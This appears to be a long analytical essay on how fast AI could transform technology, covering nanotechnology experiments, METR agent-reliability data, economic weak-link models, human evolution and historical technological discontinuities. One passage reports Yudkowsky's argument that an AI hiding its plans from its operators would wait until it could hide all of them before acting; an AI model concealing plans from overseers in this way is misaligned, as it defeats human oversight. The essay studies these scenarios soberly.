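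According to the Foresight Institute, machine learning programs can already predict properties of small organic molecules in milliseconds, as accurately as calculations that take hours. In the post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal expected such programs to speed up only part of the work, since good simulations of larger systems take days or weeks even on supercomputers. A reader on LessWrong replied that a patient AI could wait for weeks or even months. It could wait that long for one simulation, but a long series in which each simulation depends on the last would take years.

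### The case that experiment dominates

The best evidence that experiments are the main obstacle comes from people who tried to build Drexler's machines. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s. Its members hoped to place carbon atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, all by 2023, and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all of the project's publications were theoretical, and only one experimental team took part.

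The theorists simulated a tool that would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled away, it took less energy to rip the pair off than to leave it behind. A tool tipped with germanium failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five simulations, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. Two loaded tools would also fuse together if they met, which is much like Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem.

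A later paper from the project reported that the germanium tool worked every time in better simulations. titotal found this hard to believe, while one reader suggested that the first paper had left out the energy of vibrating atoms. Cleverer physicists might settle the question by calculation, but the quickest way would be to try the tool on real diamond, which nobody could do.

The experimental team, led by Moriarty, worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged needle by pushing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare. The team turned to silicon, where it made a tiny switch that a needle could flip, and the project never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

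titotal guessed that at the current rate of research Drexler's nanofactories would take at least 60 more years, if they were possible at all. AI would help, but people would still have to prepare samples and maintain equipment. Failed optimism is part of the case too. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

This record clearly shows that experimental difficulties stopped this project. It is weaker evidence of how long the work would take with more money and better choices, since one team spent less than a year on diamond. Moriarty had foreseen some of the trouble. In a 2004 debate, he called the theorists' most basic reaction "practically near-impossible" and warned that good needles take a lot of time and patience. An AI that knew what he knew might have begun with silicon and skipped years of calculations about diamond. Part of the apparent experimental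 difficulty therefore came from a poor choice of experiment, which better thinking can make less likely.

Failure with diamond doesn't rule out other materials either. A reader commenting on Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post by a critic of Drexler's designs, noted that *Nanosystems* also lays the groundwork for building other strongly bonded solids, some of them in solution.

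Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that titotal was answering the wrong question. He wanted to know what a million superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, could do in a few years. He guessed about a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 per cent that it would be made of diamond-like material. He expected such AIs to produce clever ideas easily, and was unsure whether they would run short of experimental data or computing power first.

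titotal still thought that a few years would be too little. If the AIs relied on human laboratories, the work would go at a human pace, and a fully automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with a whole nation's help could build one in perhaps a year or two. He admitted that his 50 per cent was made up, and thought titotal's numbers were too. Both of them took slow experiments seriously. They mainly disagreed about how quickly AIs could build better laboratories, which the diamond project can't tell us.

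### How much could an AI infer from few experiments?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that thinking a thousand times faster would not produce inventions a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply mainly that thought can replace some experiments and improve others. A very intelligent AI might notice that old data already contain the answer. It could run many rough tests at once, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It could also design a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true.

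Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data in 1919, when they used an eclipse to measure how much the sun bends starlight. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell Einstein was right without waiting for the eclipse.

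Einstein's case suggests that an excellent theorist can learn far more from existing data than most scientists do. But he was looking for a simple law that applied everywhere, and Mercury's orbit had been on record for decades. Nanotechnologists already know the relevant laws, but they often need much more local facts that no archive contains, such as which atoms are at the end of a particular needle today.

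The supplement's example from engineering is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This shows that people can greatly reduce a bottleneck by working on it. However, the project still took 13 years, and the quick final stage depended on tools researchers had spent the earlier years developing.

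Designing for every possible result works best when there are few possibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares mention navigation satellites that carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, to allow for two theories. With ten independent yes-or-no questions, an engineer would have to allow for 1,024 combinations, and a machine with 100 moving parts could raise many more than ten questions.

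They also suggest engineering a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that an AI could run biological experiments without waiting for human technicians. This could save a great deal of time if it worked, but inventing the bacterium would itself require experiments.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point to algae as proof that microscopic, solar-powered factories can copy themselves in less than a day. They think an AI could use ribosomes to make its first tools, then use those tools to build with stronger materials. Their best guess is that inventing nanotechnology seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase need not be very long. Algae are good evidence that such machines are possible, but evolution took billions of years to produce them, so they are weak evidence about how many experiments a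 designer would need.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do, but they don't show that it would need very few. Their argument is weakest for the problems with needles and surfaces that Moriarty's team couldn't solve.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei discussed the same limits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested asking how much extra output more intelligence would bring, as economists do for one more worker or machine. He said the benefits are limited because cells and animals grow at their own pace, some fields lack data, chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and human habits change slowly, and some things are physically impossible.

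He expected intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time, but he rejected both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would barely speed up science. In biology and medicine, he predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes somewhat further, claiming that AI could drive a century of progress in technology in general in a few years.

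Amodei based his numbers on his informed judgement as an executive, not on a model of laboratory work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he again imagined AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, this time mainly to discuss its dangers. None of this conflicts with the scaling view, since slow laboratories could hold general AI back no matter how people built it.

### A ten-year project

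Suppose that people would need ten years to invent something, with four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. Suppose too that they can't do both at once, because each experiment depends on what they learned from the last. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster and needs only a fraction *f* of the experiments, the project takes 4/*s* + 6*f* years:

| Who does the work | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
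|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| AI that thinks 100 times faster | 0.04 years | 6 years | 6.04 years |
| The same AI, needing half the experiments | 0.04 years | 3 years | 3.04 years |
| The same AI, needing a tenth of the experiments | 0.04 years | 0.6 years | 0.64 years |

Thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.7 times faster. At that speed, the thinking takes about two weeks in total, so even infinitely fast thought would save only two more weeks. To finish in one year, a tenfold speed-up like Amodei's, the AI would have to eliminate 84 per cent of the waiting.

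More laboratories would not necessarily achieve this. If the six years consist of 24 rounds of experiments lasting three months each, extra equipment lets the AI test more ideas in each round but does not shorten it. To finish sooner, the AI has to learn enough from each round to skip later ones, or find a faster kind of test. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports simulations in which choosing better hypotheses reduced the number of wasted tests, but the fixed time per test still limited how quickly the search could finish.

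The split between four years and six is invented, and nobody knows the real one for nanotechnology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. It suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need. It could name only one public example, a study of solar power by Damon Binder, who estimated that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double a simple solar power system in weeks.

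Epoch AI defends this kind of forecasting with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space. His theory was right, but it came 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Money and war affected that delay as well as engineering, so it doesn't measure how long the experiments took.

A jump in AI's ability therefore need not produce a jump in technology. In the ten-year example, general AI could far surpass every human scientist on the day it arrived and still need six years to produce the invention. AI's problem-solving ability would rise suddenly, and new machines would then appear at a faster but fairly steady rate. This weakens Ngo's first conclusion only if "a sharp discontinuity" means a sudden change in the physical world, rather than in the AI's own abilities.

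The delay also depends on what people have done before general AI arrives. If laboratories had run all the necessary experiments but nobody had understood the results, the same AI could finish the project in about two weeks. A sudden jump in technology is most likely in fields that have plenty of data and good tools but lack the right idea. Diamond mechanosynthesis was not such a field when Moriarty's team gave up, because they could barely see the surface they wanted to build on.

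## When does a hard task produce a jump rather than a gradual rise?

New technology can arrive quickly even if AI improves smoothly. When an invention takes many steps and failing at any one of them ruins it, modest improvements at every step can turn a hopeless project into a likely success.

Suppose an invention has *n* necessary steps, and an AI does each one correctly with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps, the results are:

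| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 20 | The same, with one retry per failed step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

An AI that gets 80 per cent of the steps right may look nearly as competent as one that gets 95 per cent right, but it completes the project about 30 times less often.

The middle column applies when nobody checks the work. In the last column, someone notices every failed step and the AI retries it once, with a fresh chance of success. At 80 per cent reliability, this raises the project's chance of success from 1 per cent to 44 per cent, so checking makes success rise much more gradually as reliability improves. Without checking, a hundred independent attempts at the whole project at 80 per cent reliability would give a 69 per cent chance of at least one success, though few laboratories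 could afford a hundred attempts at nanotechnology.

The steps may not be independent either. If one underlying skill decides all of them, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of completing the project is *p* and the steep rise disappears. In Yudkowsky's threshold view, the decisive abilities appear together. If he is right, multiplying the chances of the separate steps does not explain the jump, and the underlying ability itself has to arrive suddenly.

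Steps also differ in difficulty. If AI has a 99 per cent chance of completing each of 19 steps and a 5 per cent chance of completing the twentieth, the project succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. Perfecting the 19 easy steps would raise that only to 5 per cent. This is a numerical example of Yudkowsky's missing block. How suddenly the invention arrives depends almost entirely on how suddenly AI learns the one hard step.

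### How AI agents fail on long tasks

The best data on multi-step work come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and records how long each task takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fits the results from 170 tasks, mainly in computing. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

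The rule is only roughly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those tests, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. The rule predicts that it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 19-minute tasks, but METR estimated that it reached that rate only on 15-minute tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time are generally four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, whereas the rule implies a factor of about three.

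People also do better on long tasks than the rule implies. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the rule, that would mean a success rate of about 6 per cent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

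Hamilton (2026) doubted that two days of work is just two hours of work repeated, since longer tasks also tend to be harder. He fitted a curve that let the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate fell as the task went on for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

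He may have given it up too soon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within each task. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so most of the tasks that remain are easy. When Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task, the results for five leading models in an older METR data set suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task. But this finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the results from newer data are unclear.

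The repeated runs also show that trying again helps less than the simple model predicts, because an agent that fails a task tends to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all the runs of a task had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in only about 60 per cent.

Other tests support the broader point that being good at the parts does not guarantee success at the whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that agents that meet most of a plan's individual requirements often fail to produce a plan that meets them all. The exact steepness is much less certain, especially at high reliability. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predict an agent could complete 99 per cent of the time.

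### Steep is not the same as sudden

The table of 20 steps doesn't show how quickly AI improves. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 99 per cent in one year, the chance of completing the invention rises from 1 to 82 per cent in that year. If the same improvement takes fifteen years at an even pace, the chance is about 5 per cent after five years, 22 per cent after ten and 82 per cent after fifteen, and no single year adds more than 19 percentage points.

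Even the slow version can look like a jump. The gain in the fifteenth year equals about 22 years of progress at the average rate of the first five. A count of finished inventions would show a large jump even though measurements of the individual steps would show a straight line.

AI agents have been improving at a speed between these two. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's finding that the length of tasks that agents can complete with 50 per cent success has doubled every four to seven months. On Ord's original rule, their failure rate per minute of work has halved just as often. The chance of completing a long project would then rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about four and a half halvings, or 18 to 31 months, which is fast but leaves time for people to see the success rate climbing.

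These numbers do not depend on how many steps the project has. If the failure rate per step keeps halving at a steady pace, a project with 40 steps follows the same curve as one with 20, but one halving later, and a project with 20,000 steps follows it about ten halvings later. In this model, making an invention harder by adding steps delays its arrival but does not make it more sudden. This is consistent with Ngo's inference about timing, but his inference about a jump needs a different kind of difficulty, such as a step that no available AI can do at all.

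METR's tasks are also easier to score than laboratory work. Nobody has measured how reliably AI performs the steps of inventing nanotechnology, or how fast that reliability is improving.

### People fill the gaps

So far we have assumed that the AI must do the whole task alone. In practice people will do the parts the AI can't, as Ngo argued, which makes partial ability useful.

An AI might be 99 per cent reliable on 15 of the 20 steps but only 50 per cent reliable on the other five. Alone, it would complete the project about 3 per cent of the time. If people who are 99 per cent reliable did the five hard steps, the project would succeed 82 per cent of the time. A later AI that did those five steps as well as people do would save time but would not raise the chance of success above 82 per cent.

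How much time it saves depends on how much work people still do. If AI does a share *f* of the work in negligible time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes 1/(1 − *f*) times faster:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up | Length of a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 100 times | about 5 weeks |

The early gains are gradual. Automating the first 10 per cent of the work makes a project only 1.1 times faster, while going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles its speed. If AI took over another five percentage points every year, projects would go twice as fast after ten years, ten times as fast after eighteen and twenty times as fast after nineteen. In the twentieth year, AI would take over the last of the work and the formula would set no limit on speed.

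Gap-filling therefore smooths the beginning much more than the end. Yudkowsky said his own model included something like it, and the formula is consistent with both his view and Ngo's, depending on how the last human tasks disappear. For example, if the human share halves each year, the speed-up doubles each year, without a jump at the end.

The speed-up also rises less steeply near the end if AI needs some time for its own share of the work. If AI works 100 times faster than people, the speed-up is about 50 when it does 99 per cent of the work and 100 when it does all of it. Waiting for experiments also limits *f*. In the earlier example, where six of the ten years were spent waiting, AI that speeds up only the thinking can't push *f* above 40 per cent.

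### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole countries. A weak link is a task that limits total output because more of other tasks can't make up for it. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this idea to model the American economy. The model's key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

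They first asked what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. They assumed that all the intellectual work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy, and with σ at 0.3 the gain was 18 per cent. With the same σ, infinite productivity at 95 per cent of tasks would raise output only about 3.6 times.

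These gains are small partly because the exercise keeps everyone in their old jobs. In a research project, people who no longer do one step can move on to the next. Tadepalli's model of AI research allows this, and its limit on output becomes 1/(1 − *f*) when tasks cannot replace one another at all.

In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, automation continues and speeds up the search for new ideas. If automation follows its historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is an artefact of the mathematics, but the explosion comes only when the last weak links, the essential tasks that still need people, disappear. This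 is the steep final stage of gap-filling, on the scale of a national economy.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a bottleneck in research: computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because he expects automation sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

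The simulation is good evidence that automating most of an economy need not transform it quickly. But it assumes that machines take over tasks one after another as they become cheaper than workers, which makes it poor evidence against Yudkowsky. A general AI that learned all intellectual work at once would violate that assumption, though physical work would still limit output. The historical estimates are also shaky, because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over and when. Jones and Tonetti called this a heroic measurement. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

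### Chimpanzees and humans

Humans are the main example of a threshold in intelligence. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon.

Ngo once found it fairly convincing that AI would rise quickly because humans had. After looking at the details, he concluded that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human rise and that AI training would not repeat that shift. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts, and that people imagine a smooth history for AI only because they do not yet know what will happen. Human history had a threshold in communication or culture, so he guessed that AI would have some strange ones of its own.

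Fossil skulls suggest that brain size, at least, changed gradually. A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, and a modern human's about 1,350. Australopithecines, early relatives of humans, had brains of around 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago, and those of the later *Homo erectus* ranged from about 600 to more than 1,000. Skulls preserve little evidence of how a brain was wired, so a sudden improvement in its organisation remains possible. But in a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that human brains give no strong evidence of such a jump. Larger brains and gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture could explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

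Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, thought this should make Yudkowsky more open to general AI arriving through steady work on existing methods. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew where earlier machines had failed, and it did not need new materials to do so. He was right that gradual changes in the parts can produce an abrupt result. Cotra answered that, on Christiano's view, the first flight had little effect on travel until people had spent decades improving aircraft.

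The archaeological record shows an even longer delay, with most technology appearing long after whatever threshold human brains crossed. Human relatives were making stone tools at least 2.6 million years ago, and they made handaxes for more than a million years with only slow changes. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with a brain roughly as large as today's, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

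Culture may explain how gradual changes in brains had such a large effect. Chimpanzees have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but they rarely improve on them. Human toddlers are about as good as chimpanzees at simple puzzles involving space and quantity, but far better at learning from others. Suppose each generation keeps a share *r* of the knowledge it inherits and adds one unit of its own. Knowledge eventually levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) units, which is 2 if each generation keeps half, 10 if it keeps 90 per cent and 100 if it keeps 99 per cent. Slightly more faithful learning can therefore produce a far richer culture without a sudden change in the brain.

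If this is the threshold humans crossed, AI has already passed it, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and computers can copy a trained model without error. Ngo's reply is persuasive on this point, but it can't rule out other kinds of threshold. Human evolution is only one case, so we can't infer from it how common such thresholds are.

Ngo's claim that a more advanced species would have made our own rise more gradual is harder to test. Early humans lived alongside other toolmakers, including Neanderthals, but none seems to have been far enough ahead to teach them much. Apes raised by people are a closer comparison. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to communicate with hundreds of symbols and to strike sharp flakes from stones. Teaching took him to an intermediate stage well beyond wild bonobos, as Ngo would expect, but he never began a tradition of improving tools,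 so a gap remained between him and humans.

People could teach Kanzi but could not enlarge his brain. Yudkowsky thought a similar limit on humans was a major reason to expect AI to rise faster than they did, since human brains don't "scale and mesh", while developers could run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected in 2021 that it was difficult to make a trained network use more computing power while it was running. That objection is weaker now because reasoning models, which AI companies began releasing in 2024, work longer on harder problems. An AI that crossed a threshold could therefore exploit its new abilities far more quickly than early humans did. But developers can also use a lot of extra computing power to get a little of a new ability from a weaker system, before a stronger one can provide it with much less.

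## Does the record of technology and of AI so far point to a jump?

The best-known argument for a gradual takeoff starts from weaker forerunners of this kind. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build it first. By his argument, before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one. That weaker AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the stronger one would. The stronger AI would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing very fast.

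Christiano expects smooth progress in qualities that people are working hard to improve, but he thinks other qualities can change abruptly. He argued that humans left chimpanzees behind so quickly because evolution had not been selecting for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to grow smoothly.

Yudkowsky commented on the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and he and Christiano published the comments with their conversation. He more or less accepted the first step and rejected the second. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile was almost but not quite critical. He argued that a design with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not work 95 per cent as well as the finished one, and asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as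 Amazon.

He also argued that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what an AI does. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators has good reason to wait, whereas one that can hide all of them can act. In other cases a large improvement makes almost no difference. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly help, because design is no longer the slow step.

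These examples show that Christiano's second step can fail, but not how often, and Yudkowsky chose them because they suited his case.

### Counting jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised in 2020) examines how often technology jumps. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new data point, the researchers calculated where the old rate of progress would have put the trend by that date, then converted the excess into years of progress at that rate. In their example, a quantity stands at 600 units and grows by two units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

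The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years. They called it robust if the earlier trend was so clear that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
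| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
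| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. Large, robust jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of progress in an average trend.

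Several of the ten were of little use at the time. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large would be good. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable stopped working after about a month. These cases fit Christiano's condition quite well, since few people were competing to build the largest ship or fire a shell as high as possible.

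Nuclear weapons fit it less well, because armies had wanted better explosives for centuries. Grace lists four things that might explain the jump: a new source of energy, an enormous project, physicists who saw the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. If Yudkowsky is right, general AI has something like a critical mass too. But companies have been spending heavily on AI for years, so general AI is unlikely to follow late recognition and a sudden rush of money, as the bomb did.

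Two of the ten jumps, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, came with major discoveries in basic science. This matters for Ngo's inference because it suggests that a deep discovery can make technology jump. However, most deep discoveries seem to change technology gradually. Grace counted about 70 twentieth-century discoveries of similar importance on a list of scientific breakthroughs, and most of them probably brought no new capability straight away. Penicillin was on the list, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis.

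The size of a jump also depends on how the researcher extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. Naval ships of the period were growing faster than that, and if all ships followed the same accelerating curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead. *Discontinuous Progress*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, reports the same problem with journeys around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally.

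### Sempere's count

Sempere later tried to avoid the bias that comes from looking for jumps. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged whether it had ever jumped. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big (24 per cent of the technologies), including those in aviation, radar and aluminium. He thought nanotechnology had probably never jumped.

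His rate is lower than the 32 per cent in AI Impacts' hand-picked trends, but well above the 5 per cent often cited in the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. One reason is that he relied on judgement where good data did not exist. For example, he counted printing as a big jump, while AI Impacts found the earlier trend in book prices too unclear to tell whether it was one. He admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. One reader objected to his including the transistor, because the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate when the key type of transistor appeared in 1959.

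Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave four of 50 technologies, or 8 per cent. A member of AI Impacts replied that the two studies had eight technologies in common, and that AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of them. Three in eight is close to a third, but eight cases is a small sample.

The rate is also high because Sempere counted jumps at any time in a technology's history, while the takeoff debate is about a jump when general AI arrives. The first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. Sempere therefore gave a technology that jumps at all about a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year. If 10 per cent of technologies ever have a large, robust jump, the chance that a given technology has one in a given decade is only about 1 per cent.

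He thought AI was more likely to jump than most technologies. He put the chance that it ever would at about 30 per cent and, if it does, the chance of a jump each year at 2 per cent. Together these give about 5.5 per cent for a given decade, close to the figure he had objected to. He called the adjustment unprincipled, and noted that such rates might apply only while people are doing the research.

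### Do bridges tell us anything about minds?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that evidence of this kind had much to do with AI. In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, he imagined two universes, only one of which contains an undiscovered algorithm that can reason about science as well as a person can, without needing enormous computing power. He saw no reason why bridges or ships should improve more suddenly in the universe with the algorithm.

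Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He compared Christiano and Shulman to observers at the dawn of humanity who study how high different species fly to work out how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere.

Cotra thought they had misread the purpose of the study. AI Impacts was asking how often someone finds an idea that greatly improves a technology all at once when people are putting a lot of resources into improving it. For that question, bridges and AI only need to be alike in that people are trying hard to improve both.

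Shulman gave the better reply. The record covers a vast number of ideas, including ideas in computer science, and he said that progress still averaged out across thousands or millions of contributors because the ideas were not too "concentrated and lumpy". He already expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI was improving its own hardware and software. An unprecedented algorithm arriving just as that acceleration began would be a "separate, additional miracle". He thought each event might be possible, but that the two together were much less likely.

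Sempere's rates give a rough idea of how much less likely. Multiplying a 30 per cent chance that AI ever jumps by a rate of 2 per cent a year gives about 0.6 per cent for any one year. The chance of an independent jump in the same two-year period that the acceleration begins is therefore a little over 1 per cent.

But the two events may not be independent. On the threshold view, discovering the algorithm starts the acceleration, so there is no coincidence to explain. Faster research would also turn up rare ideas more often. If research were going ten times faster, one year would offer ten years' worth of chances to find one. The trend would be steeper too, though, so a discovery of the same size would put AI fewer years ahead of the trend.

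Shulman's argument is therefore strongest against someone who already expects feedback to accelerate AI and predicts a great discovery as well. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, whose claim is about what general intelligence is like. Shulman also offered evidence on that question, pointing out that AI had been passing human ability in one field after another over decades, and was learning a great deal of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a brain. He thought both suggested a smoother process than the rise of modern humans.

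### If invention is hard, general AI may change less

Bensinger also suggested that bridges might matter as evidence of how tractable the world is, meaning how easily people can understand its principles and use them. A very tractable world would have many enormous breakthroughs in its history, and general AI would have an enormous effect there too. Our world looks much less tractable, so he reasoned that we should expect general AI to have much less impact here, even if a secret algorithm suddenly produced it. Ngo endorsed this argument, though he thought he gave it less weight than Christiano did.

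The argument uses the difficulty of invention as evidence against a sharp takeoff. Imagine two fields in which the first advance takes a year of research. In the easy field, every later advance also takes a year. In the hard field, each advance takes twice as long as the one before. A general AI that did 100 years' worth of research overnight would make 100 advances in the easy field but only six in the hard one, since six take 63 years and a seventh would bring the total to 127. By AI Impacts' measure, both fields would jump by decades, but the world would change far more in the easy one.

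The difficulty of invention both supports and weakens Ngo's first conclusion. It leaves narrow AI with more problems it can't solve, so general AI has more to add, but it also means general AI gets fewer inventions out of any advantage it has.

The historical record is a limited guide to tractability because it shows only what humans have been able to invent. Someone judging by what chimpanzees had invented would have thought the world almost completely intractable. The tractability argument is more convincing where the difficulty would remain for any mind, as with slow experiments, than where people have simply failed to think of the right idea.

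Ngo added that innovation in bridges and AI might also be similarly competitive. When many groups race to improve the same thing, one of them usually makes each small gain as soon as it becomes possible, which leaves fewer large gains available. AI research is much more crowded than it was in 2021, so this consideration now favours smooth progress, at least in the abilities that companies compete on.

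### What the Wright brothers' aeroplane changed

In a debate with Cotra, Yudkowsky compared the arrival of general AI to the Wright brothers' first powered flight, at Kitty Hawk in 1903. Cotra explained that, on Christiano's view, the equivalent moment in AI had already happened. She suggested it was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to use such networks.

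They disagreed partly because they were measuring different things. Yudkowsky cared whether a machine could fly at all. Cotra said Christiano would look at something many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody had been trying to increase "height flown".

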